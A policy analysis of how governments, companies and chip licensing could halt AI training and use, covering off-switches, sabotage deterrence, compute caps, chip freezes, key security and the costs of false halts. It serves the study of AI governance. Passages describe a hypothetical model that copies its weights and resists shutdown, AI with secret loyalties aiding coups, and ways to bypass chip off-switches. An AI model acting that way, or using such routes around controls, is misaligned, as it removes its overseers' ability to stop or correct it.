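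Governments could use chip licensing to build a mechanism for halting AI training. Whether one member could halt everyone would depend on who issued the licences. If a single agency signed them for chips worldwide, it could stop training everywhere by refusing. If every participating government had to sign each licence, any one of them could stop training everywhere. If each government signed only for chips on its own territory, a worried government could stop training only there. States would find this last version easiest to accept.

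Britain's plan is the least ambitious and the only one backed by a government. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which gives anyone the power to halt AI.

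The G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding, so a member could block any clause it disliked or ignore the compact after signing it. The compact would therefore not give any government the power to halt AI. It could still help by getting incidents reported, since someone has to know about a danger before they can halt the system involved. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain would not gain a new domestic power in the meantime either.

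### Vetoes by sabotage

Some strategists think the most powerful states can already stop each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate them, by cyberattack or in the extreme case by attacking data centres. Because each side knows this, they argue, each has reason to hold back. The three writers call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

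If they are right, this is a veto that chip supply and regulators have failed to provide. Any one of several states could stop a training project anywhere, without the owner's consent and without controlling any input. But only states with strong intelligence services and the means to attack would have this veto, which rules out a cautious country such as Switzerland. A state might also use it because it feared losing a race, even if it thought the AI was safe.

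The veto also has to be very reliable to deter a government from a project with a large payoff. Suppose the project would be worth ten times its cost if it succeeded and nothing if it were sabotaged. The government would still expect to gain by going ahead unless sabotage had more than a 90 per cent chance of working. At a 50 per cent chance, the expected return would be five times the cost. Fear of war might deter the government anyway, but then it would be deterred mainly by the threat of war rather than by the veto.

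Critics have focused on whether rivals can see each other's progress. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile attack is unmistakable. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states have no comparable sign that a rival is close to superintelligence, so they could miss a breakthrough that needed little new hardware, or attack a harmless project. Abecassis (2025) of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM*, adds that deterrence needs a line that both sides recognise and that a state crosses early enough for the other to respond, but a "bid for dominance" is hard to identify until it is nearly complete.

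A second objection is that this scheme requires someone to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction deterred a first strike by promising retaliation. The victim might have nuclear weapons and might not believe that the attacker only wanted to stop a computer project. A state that expected sabotage could also hide its work or spread it across many sites, which would make an attack less likely to succeed and tempt rivals to attack sooner.

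In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that governments can manage the uncertainty as they did in the Cold War, by talking to each other and making their limits clearer over time. One limit could be against attempting to hand AI research over to AI systems. Their argument is strongest for huge projects in a few known data centres, which spies and satellites can find. It is weaker if progress comes from better algorithms, and it does not help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

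## Estimates of how fast a halt would bite and how long it would last

Without a chokepoint, a worried developer can slow down only its own work. Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei calls this a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

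The AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, estimates that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

The rest disappears because Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments while training waits, so the run that starts in January will use better methods than the November run would have. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this accumulated stock of improvements an algorithmic overhang.

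One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay.

### Waiting periods and research budgets

Amodei has also proposed a rule for the whole industry. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself. In annawang's design, the developer would file a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor and could use that model only for safety testing until the waiting period ended.

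*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are far longer than the two or three days for Anthropic's postponement, but the restrictions differ. The postponement happens once and does not restrict research, while a waiting period applies again to each new model and each time keeps the best available tool from the people and AI systems doing the research.

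Each wait still delays progress by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest. If all research stopped for 14 days after each one, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure. Häggström compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

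A limit on research compute would do more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make AI more capable. In its example, a company without the cap uses 64 per cent, so the cap would cut that share by more than three quarters. Companies would log every job on their chips, and an independent auditor would check the totals.

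| Restriction | Estimated delay | Delay to what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
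| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | Rapid self-improvement by AI | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates are not independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and the other authors belong to the group. Lifland's figures for the 60- to 90-day wait are medians with wide ranges. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Larsen and Dean describe their figure as rough.

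In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow research immediately and a waiting period to help more in the long run. They would ideally combine the two.

Of these measures, only the cap might bring the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. A veto holder that could stop every developer's experiments as well as training runs would do much better. Nearly every day of that halt would be a day of delay, because researchers could continue only the work that needs little compute.

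### If only American companies stopped

The American government could bring about part of a worldwide halt by itself. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a temporary ban on improving the most capable models. Officials could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers, which would stop training but keep existing models running. Lifland and colleagues say the government could impose this now with little setup time, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Gentler options would reserve perhaps 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety work, or let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

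Such a halt would last only until developers elsewhere caught up. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Catching up might take somewhat longer, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer new methods to steal, as Lifland and colleagues point out.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) is less worried about the US lead. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute becomes a bigger advantage as AI systems do more of the research. That advantage could shrink if China pooled its chips or if export controls failed, two of the objections Parrack considers. Parrack also argues only that the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead, and gives no reason to think that China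 would slow down too.

Whether 6 to 12 months would be enough depends on how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary, far more than the American lead allows, so China would have to take part. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely without a pause, but would stop if he changed his mind.

### Hours, days and years

Chokepoints differ enormously in how quickly they take effect.

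| Action | Time until AI work stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Order to a company that hosts a model | Hours | Other companies' models and downloaded copies |
| Refusal to renew usage licences | Days | Chips without an off-switch |
| Refusal to issue firmware updates that chips need | Up to about three months | Chips without an off-switch |
| Stop to the supply of new chips | Existing work never stops, but growth slows over years | Every chip already in use |

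The first figure comes from the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, and the second and third come from the off-switch designs by Petrie and colleagues. Even on the fastest published schedule, not enough chips could have these off-switches before the second half of 2030.

A fast halt can also be short. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Both companies wanted their product back on the market and succeeded after making fairly small changes. Such changes would not satisfy officials who feared a fundamental problem with AI, so their halt might last longer, but they would also face pressure from many more users.

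### Freezing the stock of chips

A stop to new chips would be slow but hard to reverse quickly, because factories take time to restart and expand. How much it would achieve depends on how fast the stock of chips would otherwise have grown. If the world's AI computing power doubles every ten months, as Epoch AI estimated for Nvidia's chips, then after t months the stock would normally be

2^(t/10)

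times as large as at the start. After a year that is 2.3 times, and after three years about 12 times. A freeze forgoes this growth but doesn't remove a single chip.

Meanwhile, better algorithms make each chip more useful. At the low end of the range that Barnett collected, a threefold gain a year, the frozen stock of chips could do three times as much after a year as it can today. Without the freeze, the stock could do 2.3 × 3, or 6.9, times as much. It would have reached the threefold level in just under seven months, so freezing chips for a year delays progress by about five months. At the high end, a sixtyfold gain a year, the delay is only two months.

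Developers could also move chips from inference to training. If inference uses four times as much compute as training, a company that stopped serving customers could increase its training compute fivefold without buying more chips. If training compute normally doubles every ten months, that equals 23 months of growth. Few companies would give up all their customers, but a government running an urgent national project might make them do so.

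### Less compute also means slower research

The threefold gain is probably too high for a frozen world, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They test an idea on a small model, then on a larger one, and most ideas fail. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the AI testing organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes half of the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

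In their model, the efficiency of algorithms, A, improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones run out. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer discoveries. If compute grows at half its former rate, the time horizon also grows at half its former rate.

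If compute stops growing, algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. The last column below assumes β = 1, meaning that a fixed stock of chips adds the same amount of efficiency every year, starting from today's pace, which would triple efficiency in a year. All figures are multiples of what the world's AI chips can do today.

| Years after the freeze | No freeze | Freeze, efficiency still triples yearly | Freeze, research limited by compute |
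|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 48 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 327 | 27 | 4.3 |

After three years, the freeze has bought about 15 months if efficiency still triples every year, and about 27 months if compute limits research.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use much the same algorithms but differ in training compute. In both families, each proportional increase in compute raised the time horizon by a similar proportion, as the theory requires, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They consider this consistent with the theory but not decisive. The check also tests only the link between compute and ability, and provides little evidence on whether experiments limit the discovery of new algorithms.

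In the model, the slowdown in spending that OpenAI itself forecasts after about 2028 delays AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years for agents that succeed 80 per cent of the time. But the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without needing more chips. In a version where researchers' labour also matters, halving the growth of compute alone slows progress by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

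The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up, which would make Whitfill and colleagues' dates far too late. A freeze on chips would slow research much more if progress is limited by experiments than if it is limited by good ideas, because thousands of copies of a capable model could supply ideas using existing chips.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that many of the better algorithms come from experiments on large numbers of chips. If so, a freeze would slow the main source of progress, though only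 gradually.

### Limits that go out of date

Better algorithms also weaken any law or treaty that sets its limit in operations. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model under the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty after a little over four years. With a sixtyfold yearly gain, it would take about 13 months. The authorities would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary computing.

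One alternative is to limit a property of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves, whether the improvement comes from more chips or better algorithms. A limit on loss would therefore not go out of date in the same way as a limit on operations.

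Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable in that stage. An outside authority would also need access to the developer's internal measurements to check loss, whereas it can count chips from outside to some extent.

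### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's *The Closing Window* starts from a plan like MIRI's draft treaty and lists fifteen developments, in four groups, that could make AI harder to restrain. Efficiency gains are one of them. Barnett judges only five of the fifteen to be almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | Examples | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
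| Loss of control over hardware | Governments lose track of chips, or owners subvert monitoring | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weaker training limits | Better algorithms, training across many sites | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops or releases one | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Political obstacles | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The groups affect each other. As algorithms improve, chips that governments can't find matter more, because a dangerous training run needs fewer of them. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to monitor what people run on chips as well as what they train, and states may find that too intrusive.

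The political obstacles are the easiest to reverse in principle. The American and Soviet governments accepted inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and Barnett thinks leaders might accept similar inspections for AI if they feared a catastrophe. But nobody can make researchers forget an algorithm, so a government that waits for public opinion to change may by then no longer have the technical means to restrain AI.

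Barnett also thinks that a halt of more than a few months would need restrictions on research, because otherwise people would keep finding ways to train dangerous models under the limit. Fairly few researchers can advance the most capable systems, so governments could track them and interview them regularly about their work. That would be a serious intrusion, and it would stop working once AI systems could do the research.

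If states didn't trust the monitoring of chips, they might have to switch the chips off entirely and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would stop everyday use of AI as well as training, so public pressure to lift the halt would grow much faster. Barnett expects a halt to become more damaging as economies and armed forces come to depend on AI.

These ratings are the judgement of one researcher, Barnett, who works at an institute that wants strict limits on AI. He gives no probabilities or dates, and he admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to recognise a point of no return before passing it. He concludes that governments should prepare early by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated and paying for research on monitoring. Those steps would be fairly cheap even if the danger turned out to be smaller than he fears.

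### Open weights, small clusters and distributed training

Three developments weaken every chokepoint at once, because they spread AI over more places and more owners.

With open-weight models, there is no one company that a regulator can order to halt. Even the largest models fit on one ordinary hard drive. If a developer has shared weights with only a few partners, the authorities may be able to stop them from spreading further, though Barnett thinks this would be very hard to verify. After a public release, thousands of people may have copies.

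Open-weight models also limit how long a halt to hosted models would matter. They are only months behind, so the public would soon regain the capabilities it had lost if open-weight developers kept up their pace. But they might slow down, because some of them train on answers from American models, and a halt at the leading companies would leave them without better answers to learn from.

Small clusters make it harder to stop people from running a model. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on a cluster too small for a treaty to monitor. Most AI chips are still in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips out of official view. Barnett suggests that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from cloud companies instead, so that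 the chips stay in a few large sites.

Distributed training could extend the same problem to training. Normally the chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one data centre or in a few with very fast connections. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work longer between exchanges, so the groups can be far apart. Barnett cites several papers from 2026 on making such training more efficient, some from leading AI companies and some from much smaller groups. The companies have a commercial reason to work on this, since a single site may not have enough power or space for their largest runs.

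Distributed training still needs a large total amount of compute, so it threatens a training halt less directly than open weights threaten a halt on running models. Barnett rates it as difficult to reverse, but not almost impossible. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, limiting their memory, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for signs of such training. Each measure would put more people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI under surveillance, and internet providers might still miss a skilled opponent.

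### After a dangerous model has spread

The hardest case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. None of the ordinary chokepoints would be enough to stop it, because it could keep running even if no supplier or customer cooperated. Not every model with these abilities would be dangerous, and some might spread widely without doing much damage.

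Barnett describes a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND on what governments could still try. One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that would disrupt electronics over a wide area on the ground. Another is trying to shut down the infrastructure of the global internet. Either would affect everyone who depends on electronics or networks, including people who have never used AI. Barnett warns that even these measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses.

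## The risks of giving one party the power to halt AI

Having a chokepoint in place before a dangerous model spreads could make such drastic measures unnecessary. But whoever controlled it would have power over everyone who uses AI, and could abuse that power, use it by mistake or lose it to an attacker.

### Stopping rivals while carrying on alone

A veto holder that can stop everyone else's AI and keep its own running has a monopoly. If a company three months ahead could halt its rivals' training and research for six months while continuing its own, it would end up nine months ahead. If AI doubled the speed of the company's research during those six months, its lead would be 15 months, measured at the old pace.

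Several of the parties likely to hold the power to halt AI would be tempted to misuse it. Google and SpaceX rent chips to developers they compete with, and the US government wants advanced AI for its own armed forces.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains how such a lead could help people seize power illegally, as well as threaten competition. People who attempt this have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can defeat them. Advanced AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI systems that obey a leader without question, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to AI that excels at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. A selective halt could create that exclusive access by taking everyone else's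 away. It would also disable AI that courts, journalists or opposition parties might use to uncover a plot.

The same argument gives a reason to want a chokepoint. If nobody can stop the leading developer, it may gain exclusive access to powerful AI by winning the race. A halt that included the leader would stop the gap from widening.

Off-switches in chips would make it easy to halt AI selectively. In Petrie's design, each licence unlocks one small part of one chip, so the authoriser can approve one owner's requests and refuse another's. Petrie leaves open how the authoriser should decide. Ansari warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that established AI companies could gain influence over whoever controls access to compute, which would disadvantage academic and open-source researchers.

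One protection would be a rule that any party that halts others' AI systems must also halt its own. A cloud company could let auditors confirm that its training runs had ended. A government would have to open its military data centres to inspectors, which few governments would accept.

### Threats, favours and foreign dependence

Whoever holds the power to halt AI can profit just by threatening to use it. A company with $50 billion in annual AI sales would lose about $2.5 billion in an 18-day halt, which is how long the controls on Fable lasted. If its managers thought there was a one-in-ten chance that an official would carry out a threat to impose such a halt, they would do better on average by agreeing to any demand that cost less than about $250 million. If a court could lift an unjustified halt within three days, that figure would drop to about $40 million.

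American officials have already used their powers over AI to bargain for a share of Nvidia's H200 revenue and for fewer restrictions in Anthropic's Pentagon contract. The promises Anthropic made while Fable was under export controls are harder to judge. Early access for government testers could help find dangers, but the compute Anthropic promised is also valuable in itself.

Exemptions from a halt allow favouritism, because an official can exempt friends and refuse critics. Even an honest official would have to decide which hospitals, banks or foreign allies could keep using AI.

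Foreign buyers worry about depending on such decisions. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator asked Nvidia for supporting documents and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips.

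The regulator's statement is weak evidence that the H20 had an off-switch, because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American chips and so had a reason to raise doubts about them. But the summons came about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, and the Chip Security Act had not advanced in Congress since its introduction in May. A proposal to track chips was therefore enough to put sales at risk, even though no law yet required tracking.

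Ansari considers this kind of resistance the main obstacle to remote disablement, ahead of any technical problem. A few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would gain power over everyone who imports their chips. Countries with little advanced computing of their own would have hardly any say. The International Atomic Energy Agency, to which supporters often compare chip controls, works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off their reactors.

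Still, officials could halt AI arbitrarily even if no law gave them the power, because they can improvise, as they did with the order against Fable and Mythos. A law could require published reasons, limit the grounds for a halt and give companies a quick appeal. An official who threatened a halt to win an unrelated favour would then have to invent a safety reason that could survive in court.

Every future government could also use a permanent legal power, and threats to use it would be more believable than threats based on a doubtful reading of export law. But in June, the legal doubts did not protect Anthropic's customers. That is a reason to prefer a law, as long as it provides for review within days.

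### What a false halt would cost

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that the three companies first acknowledged problems between 6:23 and 7:45 am Pacific time and fixed them within two to three hours. It also includes a warning that even short failures can spread through customer service, software development and other work. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists the event as an AI incident that disrupted thousands of users' work, with no reports of physical harm.

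This resembled a brief, partial halt to running AI, and most people coped. They knew the services would probably return soon, and they could use other companies' models in the meantime. A halt that lasted for weeks and covered every provider would be much harder to work around.

Short disruptions have become common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises the internet-testing company Ookla's count of days when user complaints about an AI app reached more than ten times their usual level. Across four major apps, the total rose from 6 days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude. On average, each app had a complaint spike on about 14 per cent of days in the 2026 quarter. Such failures give businesses a reason to keep a second AI provider ready, but a second provider would not help if both had to stop.

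The cost of a general halt is very uncertain. As a rough estimate, if a billion people each lost ten minutes of useful time a day, and their time was worth $10 an hour, the loss would be about $1.7 billion a day. For comparison, in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, causing airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to postpone operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses at about $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

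In the earlier example of ten parties, letting any one of them halt AI was worthwhile if missing a real danger was more than about 600 times as bad as a false halt. If a halt costs $1.7 billion a day, a real danger would have to threaten about $1 trillion in damage to justify accepting one-day false halts. For 30-day halts, the damage would have to be about $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. Some catastrophes that worry AI researchers would be worse than that, but many serious cyberattacks would not.

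A halt could put lives at risk as well as cost money. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says the company's GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems, city traffic controls and self-driving cars. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, warns that disabling chips in health care or critical infrastructure could endanger people if the systems around them can't safely shut down or switch to a backup. Many of these machines use smaller processors than those that train and run large models, and an off-switch for AI chips would not have to cover them. But a hospital may also rely on a model in a distant data centre, which a halt on running AI would cut off.

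Designers have suggested several ways to make a halt less abrupt. In one, a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence expired would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features for a fee, so the idea has a commercial precedent. At 1 per cent, a cluster of 100,000 chips could do only the work of 1,000, which would end most large training runs. A hospital program that normally took 10 seconds to analyse a scan would take almost 17 minutes, which would be a nuisance for a routine appointment and too slow to help in an emergency. A dangerous model would also keep running, at a hundredth of its normal speed.

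Halting only training would avoid most of the harm to users. When the danger comes from existing models, the party with the power to halt AI could exempt essential services, but preparing a fair list takes time. The Commerce Department took two weeks to restore access to Mythos for selected American organisations. Drawing up the list in advance would save time, but someone could still run a forbidden model in any exempt data centre.

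### Stolen, deleted and captured keys

An off-switch based on licences depends on the keys that sign them. Petrie describes how a thief who obtained the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, allowing chip owners to ignore a halt, and how an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, because nobody could sign another licence. In Petrie's main design, the matching public keys are part of the circuit, so nobody could replace stolen or lost keys on existing chips.

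Petrie recommends a quorum, so that a thief needs the keys of several independent parties. Raising the number of signatures makes theft harder and accidental loss more dangerous. With ten holders who each have one key and no backups:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief must steal | Lost keys that disable the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
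| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The last column also gives the number of holders who must refuse to cause a halt. If one cautious party can stop every chip by refusing to sign, losing that party's key would stop every chip permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in different places and storing keys in devices designed to prevent copying. Backups add little risk of theft when all ten signatures are required, because a thief would still need a key from every holder.

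Backups do not help if an attacker gains control of a holder by hacking, bribery or threats. Suppose each of the ten holders has a 1 per cent chance a year of falling under hostile control, independently of the others. If one refusal is enough for a halt, the chance that an attacker could halt all the chips in a given year is almost 10 per cent. If a halt takes three refusals, the chance is about 0.01 per cent.

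Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock every chip. Suppose there are 10 million chips and each key has a 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. With a single key, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control of all 10 million chips. With 100 keys, a theft usually exposes only 100,000 chips, but the chance of at least one theft rises to about 9.5 per cent. At the earlier figure of 32 H100s per copy, 100,000 chips could run about 3,000 copies of Kimi K3. Batch keys would therefore protect a halt on the largest training runs better than a halt on running models. For both kinds of halt, they would limit the damage from deleted keys.

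Nvidia opposes off-switches altogether. Within a week of the Chinese summons, it published a statement that MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes to David Reber, the company's chief security officer. Reber calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepts software that customers choose and control, such as tools for monitoring and repair, but on his view a permanent control that the owner cannot remove is a flaw in the product.

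Nvidia had a lot to gain by reassuring its customers, especially in China, but many independent security experts share its concern about single points of failure. Petrie's design addresses part of this concern by putting thousands of blocks on each chip, and inspectors could take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. But the people and devices that hold the signing keys then become the single point of failure. Requiring a quorum reduces that risk but cannot remove it.

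The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also warns that American and allied governments would use the same chips as everyone else, so an enemy who found a flaw in the control mechanism could turn it against them. Old chips might keep their flaws for years after those flaws were fixed in newer ones. The Center fears that location tracking would lead to off-switches, because the Senate's version of the Chip Security Act required officials to study ways to modify illegally obtained chips.

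### The Clipper chip

Opponents of such controls often cite the Clipper chip. The US government announced it in April 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. The National Security Agency designed the encryption method and kept it secret.

Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how the system worked. Every chip had its own key, split between two government agencies, so investigators needed help from both. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that let investigators recover that call's key. The receiving chip would not decode anything until it received a block that passed a check.

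Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T, experimented with a related device that the NSA had provided. He found the check was so short that a user could pass it with a false block after about 65,000 automated attempts, keeping the strong encryption while preventing the government from listening. In 1994 the US government replied that its researchers had known of this weakness and accepted it because exploiting it took considerable time and trouble. Blaze calls it a very low barrier even for 1993.

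According to Blaze, this flaw let users shut the government out but did not let outsiders listen to calls, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes it as having allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. An AI off-switch would have an equivalent flaw if an owner could keep using a chip after its permission had expired. Dividing the key between two agencies did not stop users from shutting the government out, because they could get around the check without stealing a key.

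Clipper also failed commercially. Only AT&T built a full product around the chip, a telephone device that cost more than $1,000, and the government had promised to buy many of them as an incentive. By 1996 the chip was obsolete. Other encryption was available in software, and few customers wanted a device designed to let the government listen. AI developers have fewer alternatives to advanced chips, so a mandatory off-switch might last longer. Over time, though, it would help Huawei and other suppliers outside the system find customers.

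*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a paper by 15 security experts, recounts how governments gave up on mandatory access to encrypted data after a long debate in the 1990s, and opposes a new attempt to require it. An off-switch does not need to read anyone's data, so the paper's privacy concerns apply less directly, but the switch does create valuable keys that many people would like to steal.

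The Center for AI Safety gives three reasons why the Chip Security Act would not repeat the Clipper mistake. Companies could add location checks through a software update, the checks would not reveal what a chip was calculating, and the chip companies would run the process under unclassified rules, contacting the government only if they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The center also says chip operators already collect more revealing information, such as power use and temperature.

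These are good answers about location checks, but they do not justify an off-switch. The Center for AI Safety does not want kill switches in chips either, so supporters of off-switches cannot count on support from everyone who wants to track chips.

### Safeguards and what they cost a cautious party

Most of the proposed safeguards would make abuse harder, and each would also give something up.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Cost to a party that wants a halt |
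|---|---|---|
| A quorum across countries | Abuse by one government | Others must share its concern |
| Separate keys for batches | Damage from one stolen or lost key | If different parties hold the keys, each can stop only some chips |
| Orders that expire | Long false halts and open-ended threats | It must justify the halt again before the deadline |
| Court review | Orders without good grounds | It may lose time, reveal secrets or fail to prove its case |
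| Stopping the holder's own systems | Gains over competitors | It loses income, or AI it uses for defence |

The quorum is the least developed of these ways to control disablement. Ansari found that arrangements requiring several independent countries to agree had been "proposed conceptually but not designed in detail". Petrie and colleagues suggest approval by all or a majority of a fixed group of governments, but someone would still have to choose the group. If any three of ten governments could cause a halt, three close allies could use that power against a rival. Requiring support from rival blocs would prevent this, but each bloc could then block a halt, so a halt would happen only if the less cautious bloc agreed.

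A quorum weakens a cautious party more when the danger is harder to see. Suppose a government has correctly noticed a danger and needs two of nine others to agree to a halt. If each of the nine has an independent 60 per cent chance of seeing the danger too, the government will get enough support 99.6 per cent of the time. If the evidence is subtle and each has only a 10 per cent chance, it will succeed 23 per cent of the time. The quorum therefore obstructs a halt most when only one careful party has seen the danger, which is the situation a single-party veto is meant for.

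Court review and expiry dates are easier to combine with fast action, because both can take effect after the halt has begun. The Garante issued its urgent order against ChatGPT first, with its board's approval to follow. A similar rule for AI could let one party order a three-day halt and require a quorum or a court to extend it. At $1.7 billion a day, a mistaken three-day halt would cost about $5 billion, compared with about $50 billion for a 30-day halt.

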